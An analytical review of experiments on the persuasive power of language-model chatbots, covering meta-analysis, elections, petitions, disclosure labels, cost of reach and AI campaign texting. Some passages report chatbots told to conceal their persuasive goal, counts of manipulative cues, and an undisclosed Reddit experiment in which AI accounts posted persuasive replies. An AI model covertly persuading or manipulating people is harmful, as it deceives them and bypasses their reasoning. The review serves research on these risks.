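Combining studies by different teams should cover more models and topics than one team can test. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched for experiments that compared language models directly with human persuaders. They found seven suitable studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7.

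The meta-analysis converted each comparison to Hedges' g, which is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. A positive g means the language model was more persuasive than people. The pooled estimate was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so on average there was no clear difference between models and people.

The individual comparisons varied a lot around this average of 0.02. Hölbling and colleagues report an I² of 76%, which means that sampling error explains only about a quarter of the variation in results. A rough calculation from their published figures gives a prediction interval for a new comparison of about −0.2 to 0.3, so the next study could easily find a modest advantage for either the AI or the person. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular match between the two, and the later contest in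 which newer models beat expert debaters doesn't contradict it.

Hölbling and colleagues then tried to explain the variation. They tested the model family, the format (a conversation or a single message) and the topic one at a time, and none had a statistically significant effect. When they put all three into one regression, it explained 82% of the variation between comparisons, and I² for what remained fell to 36%. Several differences became significant:

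- Single messages did worse than conversations, by 0.49.
- Claude did worse than GPT-4, by 0.24.
- Political topics gave worse results than health topics, by 0.22.
- GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4, by 0.22.

Seven studies are too few for this regression. Three model families, two formats and three groups of topics make 18 possible combinations, and each study covers a different one. The regression has six coefficients, so it can match the average results of seven studies almost perfectly whatever the real reasons for their differences, just as a straight line can pass through any two points. The close fit is therefore little evidence that the regression has identified those reasons.

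The effect of format shows how little evidence there is behind each coefficient. GPT-4 is the only model family that appears in both formats. It held conversations in a study about politics, and it wrote single messages in a study about health. To separate the format from the topic, the regression has to borrow the difference between health and politics from two studies of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The coefficient of 0.49 therefore rests almost entirely on four studies. Anything else that differed between them, such as how good the human persuaders were, can look like an effect of format. (The paper also counts the formats inconsistently, with seven single-message comparisons in its summary and eight in its analysis of format.)

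Differences between the human persuaders may also explain the odd result for older models. Because g measures a model's advantage over people, GPT-3 would score higher than GPT-4 if it had been compared with weaker human messages. That seems more likely than GPT-3 being the better persuader. Later evidence also casts doubt on the result for Claude. When Chen and colleagues compared newer models directly, Claude came first in both experiments.

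Hölbling and colleagues warn that their combined regression may be overfitting and that readers should treat it with considerable caution. Their finding that results vary a lot is much more secure than their explanation of why. Having 17,422 participants doesn't make the explanation more secure, because nearly half of them (8,411) came from one study that tested only Claude in political conversations. Doubling that study's size would do almost nothing to show whether conversations persuade people better than single messages.

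### Measuring the variation

The simplest remedy is to test more models with fewer people each. Suppose 20,000 people are available to talk with a model, and models differ by a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Leaving aside the control group, the options look like this:

| Models | People per model | Standard error of the average over models (pp) | Margin of error for each model (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
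| 4 | 5,000 | 0.71 | ±0.4 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.33 | ±0.9 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.17 | ±1.9 |

With the same number of participants, testing twenty models gives a much better estimate for models in general than testing four, but a less precise estimate for each model. A team that wants to know whether Claude beats GPT-5 should test a few models on many people each, while one that wants to know about current AI should test many models on fewer people each. A hundred models would be hard to find, and many would be closely related, so they would add less information than the table indicates. Adding several small versions of Qwen also wouldn't help much if the claim is about commercial chatbots.

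The same reasoning applies to prompts, which are much easier to add than models. Researchers could write twenty differently worded versions of the information prompt and assign one at random to each conversation. If the versions gave similar results, the finding would apply to asking for information in general, not just to one team's wording.

A *crossed design* tests every model with every prompt and on every issue. This avoids the problem in the meta-analysis, where nearly every difference between models came with a difference in format or topic. A crossed design doesn't need many people in each combination. The third study had 22,304 combinations of its four models, eight prompts and 697 issues, but only 19,812 participations. Many combinations therefore had nobody in them, but random assignment still let the researchers compare models and prompts fairly. Crossing doesn't increase the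 number of models. Four models with eight prompts give 32 pairs, but the model term in the variance formula is still divided by four.

*Multilevel analysis* takes the data from such a design and estimates how much the effect varies between models, prompts and issues, with a random effect for each. It also pulls noisy results towards the average. The weight that a model's own result receives is

**weight = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + SE²)**

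where SE is the standard error of that result. With the four models above, Grok-3's weight is about 0.84, so its estimate would move from 9.05 to about 9.2. A model tested on so few people that its standard error was 1.5 points would move more than halfway to the average. This makes it safer to test many models on few people each, since an extreme result from a small group is often partly luck. But the method can't rescue a study with too few models. With only four, the estimate of σ²(model) is so uncertain that the answer may depend heavily on what the analysts assume about it in advance.

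Reporting a prediction interval needs no new data, so researchers could do it for existing experiments. They could also use it to work out how much they would gain from testing more models. With 20 models, and the same mean and standard deviation as before, the interval would shrink from 4.9–15.1 to 6.9–13.1. With an unlimited number, it would still run from 7.2 to 12.8, because the models themselves differ. Someone who needs a more precise figure for a particular new model will have to test that model.

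## Participants, topics and outcome measures

Testing more models doesn't show whether a result holds for other listeners, topics or measures of persuasion. Changing any one of these can change the result by a factor of two or more, as much as most changes of model do.

### Elections in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on real elections instead of policy issues (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, December 2025). In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people chatted with an AI randomly assigned to favour either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025) report that about six minutes with the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale.

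Chatbots had a larger effect in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where they moved the other side's supporters by up to 10 points, according to an AFP report in the newspaper Vanguard. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek.

The difference may be because Americans had been hearing about Trump for nearly a decade, so a chatbot could tell them little that was new. American voters may also hold firmer views about candidates in general. But the experiments differed in country, candidates and year, so comparing them can't separate these explanations. Testing a famous candidate and an obscure one in the same country could help researchers do so.

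The topic may also matter. In the 19-model study, an average conversation moved people who disagreed with a UK policy stance by 15.2 points, about four times the American figure. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but people plausibly change their minds more easily about housing policy than about a presidential candidate.

As in the 19-model study, facts seem to have helped. The chatbots' most common tactic was to be polite and provide evidence, and those instructed not to use facts were far less persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, says this contradicts the view that people ignore facts that conflict with their party loyalties. As with the information prompt, the instruction may have changed more than the number of facts. But greater use of facts has now gone with greater persuasion for candidates as well as policies, and outside Britain.

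Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, which Rand attributes to patterns in the models' training data. An accuracy score measured for one side may therefore not apply to the other, even with the same model and prompt.

The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. Rand says roughly one in 10 switched in Canada and Poland, and about one in 25 in the United States. These shares are close to the average movements of 10 and 3.9 points, but one doesn't determine the other. A count of switchers also needs a comparison group, since a few people will change their answer within minutes anyway. Rand points out that a voting intention isn't a vote. According to the publisher's press release on Nature Asia (2025), the effects may not recur in real political environments.

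### Paid online samples

The 19-model study used an unrepresentative sample of paid British participants. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this should matter little, because weighting the results to match the census barely changed them, and because earlier research found that effects in paid online samples track those in nationally representative ones.

The weighting corrects for some problems, such as having too few older people if they are much harder to persuade, but not for differences in traits that the census doesn't record.

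The second reason supports some claims much better than others. Suppose that the effect in the whole population is always a fixed fraction, k, of the effect in the paid sample:

**population effect = k × sample effect**

The two effects then correlate perfectly across treatments, whether k is 1 or 0.1. A high correlation can therefore show that the treatment that works better in the sample also works better in the population, but not that the sample gives the right size for either treatment's effect.

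The population could also differ by a fixed number of points instead of a fixed fraction. The correlation would still be perfect, but the comparison between treatments would change. The first row of this table uses the 19-model study's results for the plain and information prompts, and the other two rows are invented.

| Case | Plain prompt (pp) | Information prompt (pp) | Difference (pp) | Relative gain |
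|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid sample | 8.3 | 10.6 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Population half as responsive | 4.2 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 27% |
| Population 5 points less responsive | 3.3 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 68% |

The information prompt is more persuasive in every row. But it is 27% more persuasive in only one of the two invented populations, and 2.3 points more persuasive only in the other. So relative effects probably do generalise better than absolute ones, but the safest relative claim is that one treatment is more persuasive than another, without saying by how much.

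Even the ranking of messages by effect can reverse between a sample and a population if different people respond to different messages. For example, one message might move opponents by 12 points and supporters by 2, while another moves both by 6. In a sample with 70% opponents, the first message has the larger average effect, at 9 points compared with 6. In a population with 30% opponents, its average effect is only 5 points, while the second message's is still 6. Researchers can correct for this difference because they measure starting opinions, but not for differences in a trait that nobody measured.

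Even a "representative" sample normally consists of people who agreed to take a survey, so a match between two such samples is weak evidence about people who would never take one.

### The choice of topic

Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation covered a much wider range of subjects than most studies have. They tested conversations about public policy, health and finance, using simulated investment scenarios for finance (Google DeepMind, 2026). The results differed between subjects and countries, so Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing a model in the area where people will use it. A company planning a financial assistant, for instance, would learn little about its risks from a study of arguments over taxes.

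Researchers sometimes choose topics because AI has been persuasive on them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) used 60 policy issues that had shown relatively strong effects in the 19-model study. This was sensible because the study tested whether disclosure reduces persuasion, which requires some persuasion to reduce. Its chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, increased support by 12.6 points, but this is a poor estimate for policy issues in general because of how the issues were chosen.

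The 12.6 figure also can't be compared directly with the effects in the 19-model study. It is the average rise between people's first and second answers, and there was no unpersuaded control group whose change could be subtracted from it. It therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Terra is more persuasive than the older models.

### Opinions and actions

Hackenburg and colleagues measured actions as well as opinions in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants talked with a recent model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, about one of eight real petitions on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A control group chatted about a neutral topic instead. To sign a petition, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails.

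The conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second. Support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment, so someone who had measured only opinions would have concluded that the conversations had little effect.

Across the first experiment's 15 conditions, effects on support and effects on signing were almost uncorrelated. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies and found a correlation of 0.18. With only eight points, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.6 to 0.8, so the result is compatible with a strong relationship or none. The information prompt provides better evidence that the two outcomes differ.

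| Outcome | Information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Support, first experiment (standard deviations) | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| Signing, first experiment (pp) | +12 | +13 |
| Signing, second experiment (pp) | +16 | +20 |

In the first experiment, the information prompt was nearly three times as effective as the other prompts at changing opinions, but no more effective at getting signatures. In the second, it came last of the eight strategies for getting signatures. The best strategy, at 23.7 points, let the model combine all the others. The next best had the model use "implementation intentions", which means helping people plan when and how they will act.

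The two outcomes may depend on different people. Opinions moved mainly among those who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. A supporter of animal welfare has little room to move up the opinion scale, but may never have got round to signing anything. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether this lack of room alone explained the pattern, and concluded that it didn't. The result makes good sense, but it needs repeating because they hadn't planned this analysis as a main test.

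If this holds, the choice of participants shifts the effects on opinion and on action in opposite directions. For example, a study of undecided voters would find larger effects on opinion and smaller effects on action than a study of people on a party's mailing list.

Signing a petition is easy. The researchers also measured charity donations, but they caution that the results may not extend to higher-stakes behaviour such as vaccination.

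The choice of outcome can also affect comparisons between AI and people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. They found no difference between AI and human communicators in changing attitudes or behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing people's intentions. The analysis counted such things as artificial newsreaders as AI, so the result may not apply to current chatbots.

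### A month later

Hackenburg and colleagues followed up two sets of GPT-4o conversations from the 19-model study after a month and found that 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. (AFP reports about half for Britain, which is higher than the paper's figures.) Rand says about a third remained in the American election experiment. That is about 1.3 of the original 3.9 points, a modest change, though it is unusual in this kind of research for an effect to last a month at all.

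Multiplying any new result by "about a third" to estimate its lasting effect is risky, because the share that lasts varies. In the 19-model study, static messages kept about half of their effect, a larger share than the conversations did. The British follow-up also tested only GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how long the larger effects of later models last.

One follow-up can't reveal the shape of the decline either. If opinions lose the same proportion every month, the effect after t months is

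**effect after t months = immediate effect × (share left after one month)ᵗ**

If 36% of the effect survives each month, GPT-4o's immediate effect of 8.8 points would fall to 3.2 points after one month, 1.1 after two and almost nothing after six. But perhaps most people forget the conversation within days and a few change their minds for good. The effect could then fall to 3.2 points and stay there. Both accounts fit the data, but only under the second would a conversation six months before an election still have much effect by election day. A second follow-up would help to distinguish them.

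Actions don't fade the way changes in attitude can. Someone who signed a petition in March has still signed it in April, even if they have since changed their mind.

### What people know about the chatbot

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether such a notice makes a chatbot less persuasive. Their 1,500 British participants all talked with the same chatbot and knew it was outreach from a campaign promoting a policy. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. The third saw the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the stance it would argue for and the order to conceal its persuasive goal.

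| Disclosure | Rise in support (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no meaningful difference. Its estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from about −2 to 2. Disclosing the goal and instructions cut the persuasive effect roughly in half, with an estimated decrease on all 60 issues.

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking with an AI. In every group, 98–99% said afterwards that they had talked with one, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label wrongly remembered one. The experiment therefore didn't test what would happen if people believed they were talking with a human.

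Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they tested the longer disclosure only as a whole, so it is also unclear which part of it worked. Most people would become suspicious on learning that a chatbot has instructions to hide its purpose. A plain notice that "this chatbot is trying to persuade you" might have less effect.

The chatbot used the information prompt from the 19-model study, which includes an instruction to conceal the goal. That study's estimate of 10.6 points for the prompt may therefore be far too high for a chatbot that has to declare its purpose.

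*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which Tomaino and Jung told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's view on an everyday question, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants said that an AI is hard to persuade, often because they thought it has either no real opinions or fixed ones, so people may see little point in arguing with one.

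This seems to conflict with an experiment on conspiracy beliefs by Boissin and colleagues. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite it as showing that people are persuaded about equally whether they think their partner is an AI or a human. The topic might explain the difference. Someone who doesn't much care when to exercise may argue with a person out of habit but not bother with a machine, whereas someone who believes in a conspiracy may argue with either. No experiment has tested this directly.

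Tomaino's explanation for his result is plausible but less certain than the result itself, because he and Jung randomised what participants believed about their partner, not how much participants argued. The disclosure experiment gives the explanation some support, since people who had seen the chatbot's instructions reported more counterarguing and changed their views less.

Studies of labels on written messages have had mixed results. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, which moved their views by 9.74 points on average. The effect did not differ significantly between messages labelled as written by an AI, messages labelled as written by a human expert and messages with no label. But *Persuasion with Large Language Models* lists earlier studies in which an AI label had a negative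 effect. For example, people liked GPT-3's vaccine messages less when they thought an AI had written them. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because liking a message isn't the same as being persuaded by it, and attitudes to AI have probably changed since GPT-3.

People's beliefs about an AI's politics also affect how persuasive it is. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation, and it was less persuasive when they perceived it as biased. If a chatbot becomes known for favouring one party, an older estimate of its persuasiveness could be wrong even if the model hasn't changed.

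### Substitutes for human listeners

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so researchers and developers often use substitutes such as simulated listeners, ratings of how persuasive an argument is, and counts of how often a model tries to manipulate someone.

A *simulated listener* is a language model that plays the person to be persuaded. It can take part in thousands of conversations overnight, which makes it useful for training as well as testing. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained small models this way, including a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters. The small model wrote a message in favour of a claim, and a listener model then chose its stance. The reward was

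**reward = score for the listener's stance − score expected without the message**

where stances closer to the target score higher. Reinforcement learning changed only the persuader, while the listener stayed fixed. The small model reached gains comparable to those of much larger ones, and the improvement carried over to listeners built on other models.

The evidence that this would work on people is thin. Cheng and You had 45 people read 149 transcripts and judge the listener's decisions. They concluded that the listener changed its stance in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. But people can find a reaction reasonable without sharing it, and Cheng and You did not measure these readers' own opinions before and after a conversation. Transfer to other listener models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because language models learn from similar text and may share weaknesses.

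The theory behind the experiment also defines persuasion differently from the human studies. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a branch of game theory, the listener knows how the persuader selects information and updates her beliefs rationally. Suppose an official will approve a bridge only if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to finish on budget, and her initial estimate is 30%. An adviser who knows which bridges will finish on budget commits to recommending all of those and three in seven of the rest. He then recommends 60% of bridges, and half of those will finish on budget, so each recommendation raises her estimate to 50% and she approves. If he doesn't recommend a bridge, her estimate falls to zero.

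The adviser has raised approvals from none to 60%, but the listener's average belief is still 30% (0.6 × 50%). An experiment on people that measured the average change in belief across all the bridges would find no persuasive effect. Simulated listeners only approximate this ideal, but the example shows that an adviser can succeed in such a game without raising average opinion.

*Ratings* measure what a person or a model thinks of an argument. Cheng and You cite work by Durmus and colleagues in which a model's persuasiveness scores didn't correlate well with human judgements. Human ratings can also predict effects on one outcome but not on another. In the first petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how much they had learned from the conversation. Across conditions, the answers correlated at 0.87 with effects on support for the petition, but at −0.15 with effects on signing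 it. A developer who chose the conditions with the best ratings would therefore probably have picked ones that were good at changing opinions, but would have done no better than chance at getting signatures.

*Counts* measure how often a model attempts something. Akbulut and colleagues call the frequency of a model's manipulative cues its *propensity* and the model's effect on people its *efficacy*. They found that propensity didn't consistently predict efficacy, so a developer that halves the number of manipulative cues can't assume it has halved the effect. They still think propensity is worth measuring, because they regard an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as harmful even if it fails, and developers can observe attempts before they release a model. Other benchmarks count how often a model refuses unethical persuasion tasks, which measures its willingness to persuade and not its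 skill.

These differences matter when reading developers' published safety assessments. Google DeepMind's human studies expand on the manipulation results in the model card released with Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-4o rated its persuasive capabilities a "medium" risk. Such ratings are hard to compare between companies unless they come from similar tests, because a model could easily score high on a test of how rarely it refuses to persuade and low on a test of how many minds it changes.

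A developer could check whether a simulated listener or rating can replace a human experiment by testing the same configurations, perhaps 20, with both and comparing the rankings. If the rankings agree, the substitute could save a lot of money on later tests of similar models. The check would need repeating for a new outcome, since agreement on opinions wouldn't guarantee agreement on signatures.

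## Attention and reach outside the experiment

An experiment measures what happens after someone has agreed to talk with an AI. A campaign first has to find that person and get a reply, and its opponents are talking to voters too. In outline,

**net movement = people reached × share who engage × average effect on those who engage − movement undone by rivals**

A real persuasive effect of 10 points can still leave public opinion almost unchanged. Suppose a campaign texts 200,000 people in a city of a million voters, and 2% of those texted have a conversation that moves their opinion by 10 points on average. Those 4,000 conversations produce 40,000 points of movement, meaning the sum of everyone's change in opinion. If rival messages undo 15,000 of those points, the remaining 25,000 average out to 0.025 points per voter.

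Because the first three terms multiply, doubling the share of people who engage has the same result as doubling the persuasive effect. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that research has focused on the effect per person and neglected how many people a message reaches. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness. In the 19-model study, the most persuasive combinations were less than twice as persuasive as the average, while one message may reach a hundred people and another ten million.

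### The cost of getting a conversation

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to measure both exposure and persuasion. They borrow a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter must *receive* a message before they can *accept* it. Most AI persuasion experiments measure only acceptance, because they pay people to receive the message.

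The researchers measured acceptance in the Yale-led experiments mentioned earlier. In the first, 5,198 Americans chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college tuition for illegal immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or watched something unrelated. The chatbot moved support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot and the adverts raised the share of supporters equally, but the adverts did slightly better on the five-point scale.

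To study exposure, Chen and colleagues bought adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk with a chatbot. The adverts reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot, or about one for every 264 accounts reached. When the researchers then offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the advert and 248 took the survey, of whom 59% typed nothing. Only 73 people sent two or more messages, which is 0.9% of those who saw the advert.

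The cost of persuading one person is the cost of each contact divided by the share of contacts that change someone's mind. A conversation on Prolific cost $2.39, and Chen and colleagues assumed it would raise support by 5 percentage points in the longer term, so each persuaded person cost 2.39 / 0.05, or $48. The table gives their other estimates and a second calculation for the YouTube advert.

| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded person |
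|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |
| Chatbot, through Meta adverts with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Meta adverts without payment | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| YouTube advert that keeps 1% of its experimental effect | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| YouTube advert that keeps 14% of its experimental effect | $0.05 | 0.7 | $7 |

In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the chatbot looks cheaper than the advert only because they assumed that just 1% of the advert's experimental effect would survive on YouTube, where nobody instructs viewers to pay attention. They had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to estimate this share. The median answer was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%, reasoning that real campaigns often have minimal effects and that experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. For the chatbot, they assumed that all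 of the effect would survive.

It is fair to treat the chatbot and the advert somewhat differently, since a person who types replies is paying attention and a person waiting for a YouTube video may not be. But 100% is generous for the chatbot, and the researchers noticed that people recruited through Meta engaged less than those on Prolific. If the advert keeps more than about 2% of its effect, it beats even the cheapest chatbot on cost. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, quotes the published version of the estimate, $48 to $75 against $100, as a sign that persuasion is now "dirt cheap" in theory, but the comparison doesn't really support that conclusion.

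Chen and colleagues also conclude that adverts are easier to scale up. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to every one of them would persuade about 5,500 people. On Meta, the advantage of adverts is less clear. Showing the paid-conversation advert to 130 million Americans would persuade an estimated 57,000 people, compared with 21,000 for a month of YouTube adverts seen by 42 million. These are similar shares of the people reached, 0.044% for the chatbot and 0.05% for the YouTube adverts. If adverts keep 14% of their effect, they do change opinions far more efficiently, but then they're also much cheaper than chatbots. The conclusions that chatbots cost less and that adverts scale better are therefore hard to reconcile.

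The paper calls the people persuaded "votes", although the experiments measured support for policies, not how people voted. Its figures are also becoming outdated. In their later benchmark, Chen and colleagues found newer models about 1.5 times as persuasive as an advert on immigration. If the same ratio held outside the experiment, the chatbot's cost would fall by a third, to between $32 and $49. A better model would not help with the 263 people in 264 who never typed anything.

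### Text messages in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections put chatbots to work in text messages. A voter receives a text, and the AI carries on the conversation if the voter replies. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the Democratic firm Vector Political sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations. That is about 1.2 conversations per hundred texts. If each conversation had the 9.4-point average effect from the 19-model study, the firm moved opinion by

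**0.012 × 9.4 ≈ 0.11 points per text sent**

A thousand texts would thus produce about 12 conversations and 110 points of movement, nearly all of it in 12 people.

This example illustrates how limited reach shrinks an effect. Its weakest input is the 9.4, which came from paid British participants who answered minutes after talking about policies. Most campaigns care about candidates, and about opinions on election day. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues re-contacted people from their contest between AI and human persuaders, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The table shows how the result changes with other plausible inputs.

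| Input changed | Conversations per 100 texts | Effect (points) | Points per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 9.4 | 0.11 |
| Response rate from a campaign in West Virginia | 1.7 | 9.4 | 0.16 |
| Effect of the deep-canvassing prompt in the 19-model study | 1.2 | 6.8 | 0.08 |
| Effect of the pro-Harris chatbot on likely Trump voters | 1.2 | 3.9 | 0.05 |
| Effect left after 5 to 10 months | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.02 |

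The deep-canvassing row matters because Vector says it trained its AI to deep canvass. But Vector also says some of its conversations last for hours, far longer than those in the study.

Vector sells this service, and nobody outside the firm has published a check of its figures. The figures are also per text, and a campaign may text the same person several times. If everyone received five, the 3 million texts would have gone to 600,000 people, and nearly 6% of them would have talked with the AI (assuming the 35,000 conversations were with different people). The effect would then be about 0.55 points per person, but the total effect would be the same.

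People who reply also differ from people who don't, and it's hard to say which way this biases the result. Eager supporters have little room to move towards the candidate, while people willing to spend an evening texting a campaign may be unusually open to argument. Some of the conversations may not have been meant to persuade, since campaigns also use these chatbots to find out what voters care about and to score how strongly each voter supports the candidate.

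The published response rates seem to conflict. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, gave similar totals in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*, an NPR story: 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or 0.8% to 1.2%. But according to the same story, about 5–10% of people respond, which at one text per person would mean at least 125,000 responses. Both could be true if most responses are a single "STOP" or a rude word, or if the percentage counts people and each person received several texts. The story doesn't explain the difference.

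The figures for long conversations don't quite match either. According to CBS News, Santalucia said that 10–20% of people who reply stay for at least an hour. NPR reports that 10–20% exchange ten or more texts. Someone cooking dinner could easily take an hour to exchange ten texts, so an hour-long text conversation needn't mean an hour of attention.

The 1.7% in the table comes from the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, which sent 23,000 texts and had back-and-forth conversations with about 400 people. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, writes that one campaign had a response rate of 1.7% and that 10–20% of those people stayed for an hour or more. But the 10–20% figure is Vector's, and CBS News doesn't connect Vector with Parsi's campaign. Tadepalli also describes the 1.7% as everyone who responded, whereas Parsi's campaign counted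 only people who had a real exchange. His broader point that most people ignore these texts still holds.

### Does the laboratory overstate AI's influence?

Three commentators argued in the autumn of 2026 that experiments make AI look more influential than it currently is. Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a median person and a median professional. He is moderately uncertain, and gives his impression of real-world effects more weight than the experiments. Tadepalli, the most definite of the three, says that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world.

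Linch's estimate conflicts with the experiments less than it seems to, because he defines persuasion to include building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what whole groups believe. An AI could beat champion debaters in a 14-minute text chat and still be mediocre at most of these things.

Tadepalli first cites the midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, with Republicans responsible for about 90% of the spending. He argues that if the adverts had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

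A polling error can't isolate the effect of AI messages. Suppose the adverts gained Republicans one point after the last polls, while pollsters underestimated Democrats by five points for unrelated reasons, such as misjudging who would turn out. Democrats would then beat the polls by four points, as they did, even though the adverts had worked. The polls would also already include anyone the adverts had persuaded earlier. AI-generated adverts are very different from conversations, so even proof that the adverts failed would be little evidence about chatbots.

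The effect of the chatbots would also be much too small to see in the election results. If each of Vector's 35,000 conversations moved someone by 9.4 points, the average shift across an electorate of, say, 100 million would be about 0.003 points. The results would look the same whether or not the experiments were right about what happens in a conversation. The midterms are decent evidence that AI conversations didn't reach enough people to matter nationally, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the conversations worked.

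Tadepalli's other main example is foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on operations that had used its models, none of the five it documented scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some wrote replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations did fail, but the report could include only operations that had been caught, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to catch. The report also came out well before the models in the latest experiments.

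The lack of visible successes is good evidence against widespread success but poor evidence against a handful. If each successful covert operation had a 30% chance of becoming public (an invented figure), a single success would stay hidden 70% of the time, five would all stay hidden 17% of the time, and twenty would all stay hidden less than 0.1% of the time. The evidence is weaker still for uses that few people have tried. KERA News reports that Convos, a company that runs these chatbots, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and had reached roughly half of its target of over 100 for 2026.

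The argument about attention is much stronger than the argument from election results. Participants in experiments agree in advance to read what the AI writes, unlike strangers who get a text from a campaign. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the limits of their own work. They say that their conversations, which had a median length of 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce without paying people, and that platforms may block AI accounts from reaching anyone. In *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, PsyPost's account of the Yale experiments, Hedrih (2026) says that people may assume an AI in a scientific study is neutral and would probably be warier of one sent by a campaign.

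But getting attention is hard mainly for someone who has to interrupt people. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people already talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If 1% of 100 million users had a political conversation that moved them one point in the same direction, the total would be a million points, three times as much as Vector's conversations produced at 9.4 points each, and no one would have to send any texts. Whether an experiment overstates AI's influence depends a good deal on who is using the AI. It probably does for a candidate in West Virginia. For a company whose chatbot people open by choice, the difficulty of getting attention is a much weaker reason to expect less influence than the experiment found.

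A campaign could cheaply and directly measure influence per person contacted. It could text a random half of a list of voters and have a separate polling firm survey both halves before the election. The difference between the halves' answers would account for people who ignored the text, so there would be no need to multiply figures from different sources.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Linch also argues the other way, that experiments understate what AI can do because researchers don't get the best performance out of the models. Besides the technical causes covered earlier, he mentions ethical ones, such as that researchers mostly can't let a model lie about who it is, while a fraudster can. His main example is an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on Reddit without telling the participants.

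The researchers used r/ChangeMyView, a forum with nearly 4 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted AI-written replies to 1,061 posts. For each post, models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model picked a winner through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after an average delay of about 15 minutes. The draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), gives these results for the 478 posts that the original posters didn't later delete.

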